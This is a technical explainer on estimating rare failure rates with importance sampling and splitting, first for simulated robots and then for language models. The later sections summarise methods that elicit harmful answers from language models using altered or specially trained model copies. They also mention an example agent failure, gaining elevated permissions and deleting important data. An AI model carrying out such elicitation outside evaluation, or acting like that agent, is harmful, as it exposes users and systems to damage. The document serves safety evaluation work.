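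Training in effect draws the random threshold once and keeps it, so testing one copy shows how all of them will choose. A robot that plans afresh draws a new threshold each time, so one decision is a poor guide to its next. Fresh planning also spreads useful evidence across the fleet. Before any given round of trips, about 95 of the 1,000 robots will have simulated a collision, and the rest could learn from them if the robots pooled their rollouts. Copies of one policy don't vary in this way. Robots that plan afresh won't either if an engineer gives them all the same random seed, because they will then draw the same rollouts and miss the same collision.

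## Estimating a rare failure's probability by importance sampling and splitting

An engineer who knows which rule an agent follows still has to estimate how often it will fail. Measuring the shortcut's collision rate to within 10% takes about 99,900 ordinary rollouts, and measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate that precisely would take about 100 million. Importance sampling and splitting can cut the number of rollouts a thousandfold or more by making failures common in the simulator and correcting the estimate to account for this.

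### Changing the odds and correcting for it

Let p(x) be the true probability of outcome x, and f(x) the quantity to average. To estimate a value, f is the return. To estimate a failure rate, f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling draws outcomes from a proposal distribution q and multiplies each result by its importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x):

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f(x_i)$$

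The estimate is unbiased because q cancels in its expected value, leaving the sum of p(x)f(x), which is μ. This works only if q gives some probability to every outcome that contributes to μ.

Suppose the engineer raises the shortcut's collision probability from 0.001 to 0.5. Each collision then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each safe trip has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. To estimate the collision rate, the engineer averages 0.002 for each collision and 0 for each safe trip. These values have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.001, so 100 draws give the rate with a standard error of 10%. Plain sampling takes 99,900 rollouts to match that. To estimate the shortcut's value, the engineer multiplies each reward by its weight, so a safe trip's +1 becomes +1.998 and a collision's −10,000 becomes −20. The expected estimate is −9.0, with a standard error after 100 draws of 1.1, compared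 with 31.6 for plain sampling.

The variance of the estimate shows which proposal is best:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)^2}{q(x)} - \mu^2\right)$$

The sum is the average of (w|f|)² under q. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, which here is (Σ p|f|)² whatever q is. The two are equal when w|f| is the same for every draw, so the best proposal is proportional to p|f|. For the shortcut's value, it draws collisions 91% of the time, as in utility-weighted sampling, and the error after 100 draws falls to 0.63. For the collision rate, it draws only collisions. Every draw then has a weight of μ, so one draw gives the exact answer, but calculating the weight requires already knowing μ.

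The proposal of 0.5 is circular too, because calculating the weight of 0.002 requires the true collision rate. In a real simulator, this problem is avoided because a collision results from smaller random events whose probabilities the engineer knows. Suppose the brakes fail on 1 trip in 50, someone independently steps into the road on 1 trip in 20, and a collision needs both. If the engineer raises both probabilities to 0.71, about half of the trips end in a collision, each with a weight of (0.02/0.71) × (0.05/0.71), or about 0.002. The engineer needs to supply only the two small probabilities, because running the simulator shows which combinations of events are dangerous.

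### Finding a proposal before any failure has appeared

When the engineer knows which direction is dangerous, the simplest method is exponential tilting, which multiplies p(x) by e^(θx) and rescales. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, this moves the mean to θ. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a standard normal variable exceeding 4, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. The best-fitting shift moves the mean to 4.23. Estimating the probability to within 10% then takes about 450 draws from the shifted distribution, compared with about 3.2 million from the original.

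The cross-entropy method can find the shift automatically if each run has a graded score, such as the smallest gap between the robot and a pedestrian. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe these steps:

1. Run a batch of simulations from the current proposal, starting with the true distribution.
2. Rank the runs by score and set a temporary threshold so that the worst tenth, say, count as failures. Never set it beyond the real one.
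3. Refit the proposal to those runs, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one, then estimate the failure rate.

In the normal example, with large batches and a fixed variance, the threshold rises from 1.28 in the first round to 3.04 in the second and 4 in the third, even though the first batch would probably contain no value above 4.

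*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning agent controls the simulator's disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements, and tries to cause a failure while keeping the disturbances as likely as possible.

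The most likely failure can account for only a tiny part of the total failure probability. If the shortcut had 1,000 kinds of catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.00001, adaptive stress testing would find one of them, but the total risk would be 1%. The failure it finds is still a good starting point for a proposal. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* notes that a rough idea of the most likely failures is often enough, because random sampling also picks up the failures nearby.

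### Proposals for systems that run for many steps

A disturbance that is harmless at one moment may cause a collision at another, so the proposal for a moving robot should depend on its state. Let V(s) be the probability of eventually failing from state s. If each disturbance x leads to a definite next state s′, the best proposal is

$$q^*(x\mid s) = p(x\mid s)\,\frac{V(s')}{V(s)}$$

The weight of a whole run is the product of its weights at each step. Under this proposal each step's weight is V(s)/V(s′), so the product simplifies to V at the start divided by V at the end. Every run ends in failure, where V is 1, so every run's weight is V at the start, which is the failure probability.

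Since nobody knows V in advance, the program has to learn either V or the proposal itself. Corso and colleagues tried both on a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps under random pushes, where the true failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs, plain sampling had an average error of 103%. Training two proposals directly, so that each could specialize in a different kind of fall, reduced the error to 10%, while learning V reduced it to 30%.

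*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called Accelerated Policy Evaluation, which updates V after each step instead of waiting for the run to end. In a simulated left turn with a crash rate of 1.7 in a million, its estimate settled after about 1,000 runs, and three-quarters of the runs it generated ended in a crash. Plain sampling would need about 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a single crash. But over five repetitions the estimates averaged 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so any one estimate could easily be wrong by more than the true rate.

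*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a better way to fit the proposal. The program keeps a set of runs and draws a possible replacement for each one from the current proposal. It accepts the replacement with probability min(1, w′/w), where w and w′ are the weights of the current run and its replacement, and then refits the proposal to the set. A smoothed failure signal gives near misses some weight. The table shows the average error after 50,000 runs on systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000.

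| System and steps per run | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy, ignoring state | Corso and colleagues' method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk, 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another, 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground, 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The reference rates came from 10 million plain runs, which would contain roughly 200 to 660 failures, so the rates are uncertain by about 4–7%. This test therefore could not detect errors much smaller than the new method's smallest ones.

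### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting leaves the odds alone. The engineer chooses a series of levels that lead toward failure, such as coming within 2 meters of a pedestrian, then within 1 meter, and so on. The program starts a batch of runs and saves the simulator's state whenever one reaches the first level. It makes enough copies of the saved states to fill a new batch and continues them with fresh random numbers. It then repeats this at each level. The failure probability is the product of the fractions that got through:

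$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_K$$

Suppose there are six levels, each of which a run passes with probability 0.1, so that p is one in a million. If the runs are independent and there are n = 1,000 at each level, the squared relative error is approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k} = 6\times\frac{0.9}{100} = 0.054$$

The error is therefore about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million runs to do as well, compared with 6,000 partial runs here.

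Splitting needs no importance weights, so it also works when the engineer can't calculate the probabilities inside the simulator. The simulator must be able to save a state and continue from it with new random draws. If all the randomness comes at the start of a run, each copy will repeat the original. Subset simulation, a variant of splitting, handles this by making small random changes to the successful runs' inputs and keeping only the changed versions that still reach the level. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines subset simulation with a set of proposals that adapt at each level, because methods that rely on a few known failure points can overlook others.

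Splitting performs worse than the ideal when the copies share too few ancestors or the score predicts danger poorly. Suppose the simulator sets whether the brakes work at the start of each trip, and brake failure doesn't change the robot's path until the last moment. Of the 100 trips that reach the first level, about two will have failed brakes, and there is a 13% chance that none will. If none do, every later copy has working brakes, and the program can't produce a collision that depends on brake failure. Splitting on the brakes first, or including them in the score, avoids the problem.

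It is hard to say in general which method is better. Lorek and colleagues compared several methods for estimating the probability that a normal variable is above 4 or below −4, using 100,000 evaluations. Their own importance sampling method had a typical error of about 0.5%, and two forms of splitting had errors of 6% and 10%, compared with 27% for plain sampling. However, both forms of splitting did slightly worse than plain sampling when measured by the coefficient of variation.

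### When a proposal misses a kind of failure

The statistician Art Owen, whom Lorek and colleagues quote, calls importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well". A common mistake is to make one kind of failure frequent and miss another. A pendulum can fall left or right, but when Corso and colleagues trained a single proposal with continuous pushes, it usually learned to cause only one of these falls. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, but their standard deviation over ten repetitions was only 2% of the true rate, so comparing the repetitions would not have revealed the error.

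Sampling more failures doesn't prevent this. Xu and colleagues tested a version of the cross-entropy method on an easier left turn where 6.3% of runs end in a crash. It produced more crashes than their own method, yet its estimate of the crash rate was close to zero in every repetition. They suspect it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage in their work on language models.

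This shortcut can bring back the original neglect of rare outcomes. Suppose half of the robot's collisions involve pedestrians and half involve cyclists, so each kind has a probability of 0.0005. The engineer raises the probability of pedestrian collisions to 0.5 and scales everything else down, which leaves cyclist collisions at 0.00025. A set of 100 runs then has a 97.5% chance of containing no cyclist collision, compared with 95% under plain sampling. Without one, the estimated collision rate is about 0.0005, half the true figure, even though the calculated error is only 10%. If a cyclist collision does appear, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.02, which is 20 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, but like the robot's original average, it is nearly always too low and occasionally far too high.

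A learned proposal can make this worse. If no run from a state has failed yet, the program may estimate V as 0 there. The best-proposal formula then gives that state no probability, so the program never revisits it to correct the estimate. Setting a minimum probability for every disturbance avoids this, although Xu and colleagues do so for a different reason, to keep the weight at each step bounded.

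The remedy is to use several proposals, one for each known kind of failure. With M proposals and equal numbers of draws from each, the safest weight compares the true probability with the average of all the proposals:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m(x)}$$

A cyclist collision sampled from the pedestrian proposal then gets a weight of ordinary size, because the cyclist proposal could easily have produced it.

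Defensive importance sampling takes a share of the draws, say 10%, from the true distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 10. This prevents the largest jumps in the estimate but does little to find failures that the proposal distribution misses. Of 1,000 draws, only about 100 come from the true distribution, and they have about a 90% chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure. Corso and colleagues found that defensive sampling didn't improve their results, perhaps because none of the draws from the true distribution contained a failure.

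### Warning signs in the weights

Many programs report the effective sample size, which is supposed to show how many plain samples the weighted ones are worth:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that this formula ignores the quantity being estimated. With plain sampling, every weight is 1, so 100 rollouts without a collision have an effective sample size of 100. With the collision probability raised to 0.5, the formula gives about 50, although those 100 rollouts measure the collision rate as precisely as 99,900 plain ones. The paper suggests replacing w with w|f|, where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that only failures count. That version gives 0 for the rollouts without a collision if 0/0 is treated as 0. But it gives about 50 for the proposal that misses cyclists,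 because the pedestrian collisions all have equal weights.

The estimated variance is unreliable for the same reason. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance, however hard the problem is. The sample size in the proof is astronomically large, so the result matters more in principle than in practice. The paper suggests checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, and accepting the estimate only if that share is below about 1% on average. This check catches cases where a few huge weights dominate, but the paper shows that it fails when a single important outcome has yet to appear and all the other weights are equal.

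The weights should also average 1, since the true probabilities add up to 1. An average of 0.5 would show that the proposal misses outcomes that make up half of the true probability. But the proposal that misses cyclists has an average weight of about 0.9995, which is indistinguishable from 1 in practice.

A better test is to take failures found by other means, such as accident logs, adaptive stress testing or an engineer's imagination, and calculate their weights under the final proposal. The cyclist collision's weight would be 2,000 times that of a pedestrian collision, which would reveal the gap even if no cyclist collision had been sampled.

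### Proposals that are too narrow

A proposal can also cover the right region but be too narrow. In the normal example, the average squared weight is an integral of p²/q, and p²/q grows without limit as x increases if the proposal's variance is less than half the original distribution's. Lorek and colleagues show that fitting both the mean and the variance with the usual cross-entropy objective gives a proposal variance of 0.047, so the estimate has infinite variance even though the fit is the best possible under that objective.

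Most estimates here would be only about 1% too low, because values above 5 make up 0.9% of the failures and the fitted proposal draws one about once in 6,000 samples. This error would matter far more if the most extreme values also did the most harm.

More complicated proposal distributions can make the estimate fail completely. Lorek and colleagues tested mixtures of normal distributions on seven problems, including errors in an image classifier with random changes to its parameters. Without a lower limit on the mixtures' variances, an initial fitting step produced zero or unusable estimates in at least 19 of 20 runs on five of the problems. With a limit of half the original variance, no run failed. The limit guarantees that the estimate's variance is finite only for normal inputs, and even a finite variance can be too large for the estimate to be useful.

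Long runs have a similar problem because each run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose the proposal shifts a normal disturbance by 0.2 standard deviations at every step, in a direction unrelated to the failure. The average squared weight grows by a factor of e^(0.04T) over T steps, which is about 2.2 for 20 steps but almost 3,000 for 200. The engineer should therefore leave most disturbances at their true probabilities and change only those that affect the failure, at the steps where they affect it.

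### When the simulator is wrong

Importance weights correct for sampling from q instead of p, but they can't correct for a simulator whose p is wrong. If the simulator uses a brake failure rate of 1 in 50 and the true rate is 1 in 500, the collision estimate is ten times too high, and its error bar doesn't reflect this error.

Assuming independence can be equally misleading. In an extreme case, brakes fail and people step out only in the rain, and it rains on one trip in ten. To keep the overall rates at 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, brakes must fail on 20% of rainy trips and people must step out on 50%. The two then coincide on 1% of all trips, ten times as often as the simulator predicts. More simulator samples won't reveal this error, but comparing simulated and real near misses might, because near misses are common enough to measure.

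Formal guarantees also apply only to the model that the engineer wrote down. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), for example, derives error bounds that hold for a finite number of samples, but they concern the failure probability under that model.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how common the failure is and what the simulator reports about each run.

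1. If 100/p runs are affordable, where p is a cautious guess at the failure rate, use plain sampling. It needs no proposal and can't favor one kind of failure over another.
2. If the failure is rarer than that but engineers know which events cause it and how likely those events are, use importance sampling with a separate proposal for each cause.
3. If the causes are unknown but each run has a graded score, use the cross-entropy method when the program can change and evaluate the input probabilities. For a long run, use a proposal that depends on the state. If the program can only save and restart runs, use splitting. First check that the score reflects all the conditions that make a failure likely.
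4. If each run only passes or fails, and no failure has appeared, there is nothing for either method to climb toward. Try to construct a score, such as the smallest gap to an obstacle. Failing that, look for failures in weaker versions of the agent, or fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts which conditions are dangerous. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a surrogate to choose the next test, and *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses one to build the proposal when each simulation is expensive. If the search still finds nothing, report the upper limit from the rule of three, using only runs drawn from the true distribution.

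Importance sampling and splitting both need one set of runs to fit the proposal or choose the levels, and another to make the final estimate. Repeating the whole process from different starting points can reveal failures that repetitions from the same start may all miss. The method can also be checked on a milder event that plain sampling can measure, such as coming within half a meter of a pedestrian. If the two estimates for the milder event disagree, the estimate for collisions is not worth reporting.

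## Estimating how often a language model does something rare

If a language model has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each use, a billion uses will produce one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. A test of 10,000 prompts before release has a 1-in-100,000 chance of showing a failure.

Bigger tests can detect rarer behaviors, but even very large ones can miss the rarest. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write its own, and counts the bad replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations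 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them.

Some errors have nothing to do with sample size. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on this method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse a browser tool as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of that gap to differences between the replay and the real product, which more replays wouldn't fix.

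### Rare prompts and rare answers

A behavior can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because any given prompt triggers it only occasionally. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt. Both fail once per million uses on average, but someone who finds a prompt that breaks model A can use it to cause a failure every time. They would need about 690,000 attempts on model B for an even chance of at least one failure.

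The two models also need different tests. If a tester samples 10,000 answers to one prompt, that prompt will almost certainly be harmless for model A, so the test will show no failures. Trying 10,000 different prompts once each gives a 1% chance of seeing a failure with either model, but a single failure doesn't show which kind of model produced it.

Most safety tests vary the prompt and sample one or a few answers to each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much this can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and collected one answer to each by greedy decoding, then 10,000 by sampling. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

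| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge can greatly change the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's result suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers. A false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000, spread evenly over the requests, would have pushed Olmo's figure past 17.9%.

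False alarms limit the accuracy of any estimate that depends on a judge. If a behavior's true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate will settle at about 11 in 10,000, however many samples the engineer draws. Missed cases matter less, since overlooking a third of the harmful answers lowers the estimate by only a third.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

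*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small set of prompts to predict what a much larger set would contain. It starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 can look safe in an ordinary test, but that probability still provides information about worse prompts.

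The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

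In symbols, if ψₙ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

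Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider set of tests, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

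They also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behavior when each is answered once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The probability that at least one prompt elicits the behavior can be high even when no single prompt is likely to elicit it. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, it is about 63%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence. This measurement takes a single pass through the model but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

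The longest forecasts spanned about three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would span six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. That may not hold when people try to misuse a model, because they change prompts that fail and can share ones that work.

### Estimating one prompt's risk with an altered model

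Jones's forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, and plain sampling takes many samples to estimate the small ones. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often.

As with long simulator runs, the importance weights can vary widely when answers are long. Blending the copy's token probabilities with the original's can limit this variation. Another way is to let the original model finish the answer after the first few tokens, because the remaining tokens are then sampled with their original probabilities and don't change the weight.

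The method matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples contain only about one harmful answer, and the comparison left out requests for which they contained none. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 plain samples can't confirm.

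That request also shows that an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the estimate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For that request, the most harmful paraphrase had an estimated probability of 0.15%, about 300 million times that of the original wording.

An auditor therefore needs estimates for many prompts. If a share s of prompts have an elicitation probability above some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that limit is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Angell and colleagues estimated s from 30% of the paraphrases and predicted the risk in the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

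### Training a model to produce the rare event

Yang and colleagues train the altered model instead of choosing it from a few settings, which lets them estimate how often much rarer events happen. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, needs no examples of the event to start. Training rewards the altered model for moving toward the event and penalizes it for drifting from the original. If the penalty is too strong, the event stays rare, but if it is too weak, the model learns only a few of the ways to produce the event and the estimate is usually too low. The method adjusts the penalty during training based on how much the importance weights vary.

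Checking an estimate of one in a billion to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion runs. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing events whose probability they could calculate another way. Most were events like "this token appears somewhere in the text". The original model assigns the token a probability at each step. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, or until the text ends, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the text never contains the token.

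The experiments covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The table shows how many samples were needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total computation, including training.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from trained model | Plain sampling's cost relative to the new method |
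|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in order, within 10 | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |

The plain-sampling figures are close to 3/p, the number of samples that gives a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once. For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, computing fell by an average of more than 800-fold at every text length and accuracy level shown. In the last row, training uses far more computing than it saves.

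The three-token events are more informative for safety, because a real failure usually needs several things to happen. Their savings are smaller partly because they are less rare, so plain sampling needs fewer samples. They are also harder for the method, which needed only about 350 samples for a single token within 10 tokens, although that event was much rarer. When the three tokens can come in any order, the altered model has to keep producing every order, and neglecting one brings back the under-coverage problem.

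### Fixed answers to random prompts

Work on rare prompts began with a much simpler setting. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often random prompts make a model produce a particular token. Wu and Hilton always take the model's most likely next token, so a given prompt either produces the target token or doesn't. Their models had one, two or four layers, and the tokens in each prompt were drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of computer code.

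The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, which is often too few for ordinary sampling to produce such a token even once. Importance sampling over prompts gave the best estimates, but its estimate is zero if it finds no prompt that produces the token.

An alternative method can give a positive estimate without finding a prompt that triggers the rare behavior. For many ordinary prompts, it records the model's internal activations, the numbers the model uses to compute its next token. It splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This produces n² artificial combinations from n prompts, so 65,536 prompts would give about 4.3 billion. But the parts may not be independent, so some combinations may be far more or less common in reality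 than the method assumes.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the recombination with multilevel splitting on the activations. The score is the target token's lead over the strongest other token, which is negative until the target becomes the most likely token. The method still depends on a fitted description of which activations are likely, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to errors in that description. They used the same small models.

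*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies splitting to current commercial models, using only prompts and responses. A program turns random numbers into 40-token prompts, and the rare event is a response of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tenth of the first 1,000 responses exceeded 878 tokens. Two more rounds raised this top-tenth threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final batch reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

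This took 3,700 calls. Plain sampling with the same number of calls would have had about a 70% chance of finding at least one such response, so the advantage at this rarity is modest. The estimate also applies only to these artificial prompts. In tests on other models, generating the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating any of the estimates as rates in real use.

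### Scoring an estimate of zero

Comparing these methods requires a score for how far an estimate is from the truth, but obvious choices such as squared error fail for rare events. If the true probability is one in a million, squared error gives the same tiny penalty to an estimate of two in a million as to an estimate of zero, even though the first is off by only a factor of two and the second implies that the event can't happen.

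Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so a single zero makes a method's average loss infinite. Leaving the zeros out would be worse, because it would reward a method for failing completely on the hardest cases.

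Wu and Hilton get around this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted formula that turns zeros into small positive numbers. As Parulekar and Liu object, fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real audit. They propose a loss that stays finite:

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The parameter α sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an equally large overestimate. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 1.5 penalizes the two errors equally. Like the Itakura–Saito loss, this loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a method gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

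The small number ε keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero, but someone has to choose its value. When α is 2, an estimate of zero gets about the same loss as an estimate of ε would under the Itakura–Saito loss, so making ε ten times smaller makes the loss for each zero about ten times larger. A comparison with many zero estimates should therefore report their number as well as the average loss.

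The choice of α can change which method performs better. When Parulekar and Liu treated both kinds of error alike, their splitting method did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer one. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor should decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other before looking at the results.

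Yang and colleagues count an estimate of zero as an infinite error, but they report the 95th percentile of the errors, so occasional zeros don't make the reported error infinite. When Williams and colleagues compare rates, they estimate the rate for K cases in N messages as (K + ½)/(N + 1), which amounts to a Dirichlet prior with an α of ½ for each outcome. This keeps the arithmetic finite, but when K is 0, the estimate depends only on the prior and N.

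### From test events to agent failures

None of these methods has yet produced a checked estimate of how often an agent fails in a rare, serious way. The importance sampling studies used models with at most about 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. They describe how to extend the method to a conversation by multiplying the weights from each turn, but this requires a model of how the user would reply.

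An agent's failure can also be hard to turn into a training signal. Yang and colleagues consider an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. They suggest rewarding something the failure requires, such as issuing the delete command. This would produce many harmless runs, which take computing time but don't bias the estimate. A signal that covers only some of the ways to delete data is more dangerous, because the altered model may stop deleting data in the other ways.

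Replaying real work makes test runs more realistic, but it provides too few runs to measure very rare failures. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 using 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. Another language model simulated the tools' responses so that the tests couldn't damage real systems. When that model had access to the original files and past tool responses, a program could distinguish simulated runs from real ones only a little better than chance. But by the rule of three, if 120,000 independent runs produced no failures of a given kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 40,000.

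## Training and planning with failures sampled more often than they occur

To reduce the robot's collisions rather than just measure how often they happen, an engineer can make them more common in the simulator and then train or plan on the results. The engineer also has to decide whether to correct for the extra collisions with importance weights.

### With weights and without them

Suppose a collision costs 100 instead of 10,000. The shortcut's true value is then 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899, so the robot should take it. If the engineer trains the robot in a simulator where half of all trips end in a collision, the robot learns the shortcut's value in that simulator:

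0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5

It therefore refuses the shortcut. Multiplying each return by its importance weight, which is 1.998 for a safe trip and 0.002 for a collision, recovers the true value:

0.5 × 1.998 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.002 × 100 = 0.899

Much milder oversampling can also change the decision. Without weights, the shortcut looks worse than the slow route once more than 1 in 101 simulated trips ends in a collision, so making collisions ten times as common is enough.

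With the original penalty of 10,000, unweighted training happens to give the right choice, so the mistake is easy to miss. But the robot would also avoid the shortcut if the true collision rate were one in a million, when the shortcut would be worth taking.

Weighted oversampling also makes learning faster. Without it, the signal-to-noise ratio of a collision's contribution to a policy update is at most √p, or 0.032. When the simulator produces collisions with probability q and the program weights them, the limit rises to √q, or 0.71 for q = 0.5. The signal can then match the noise after about two trips instead of 1,000.

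A program that clips rewards before applying the weights still assigns the shortcut a value of 0.998, because the weights correct the sampling and leave the learning rule unchanged.

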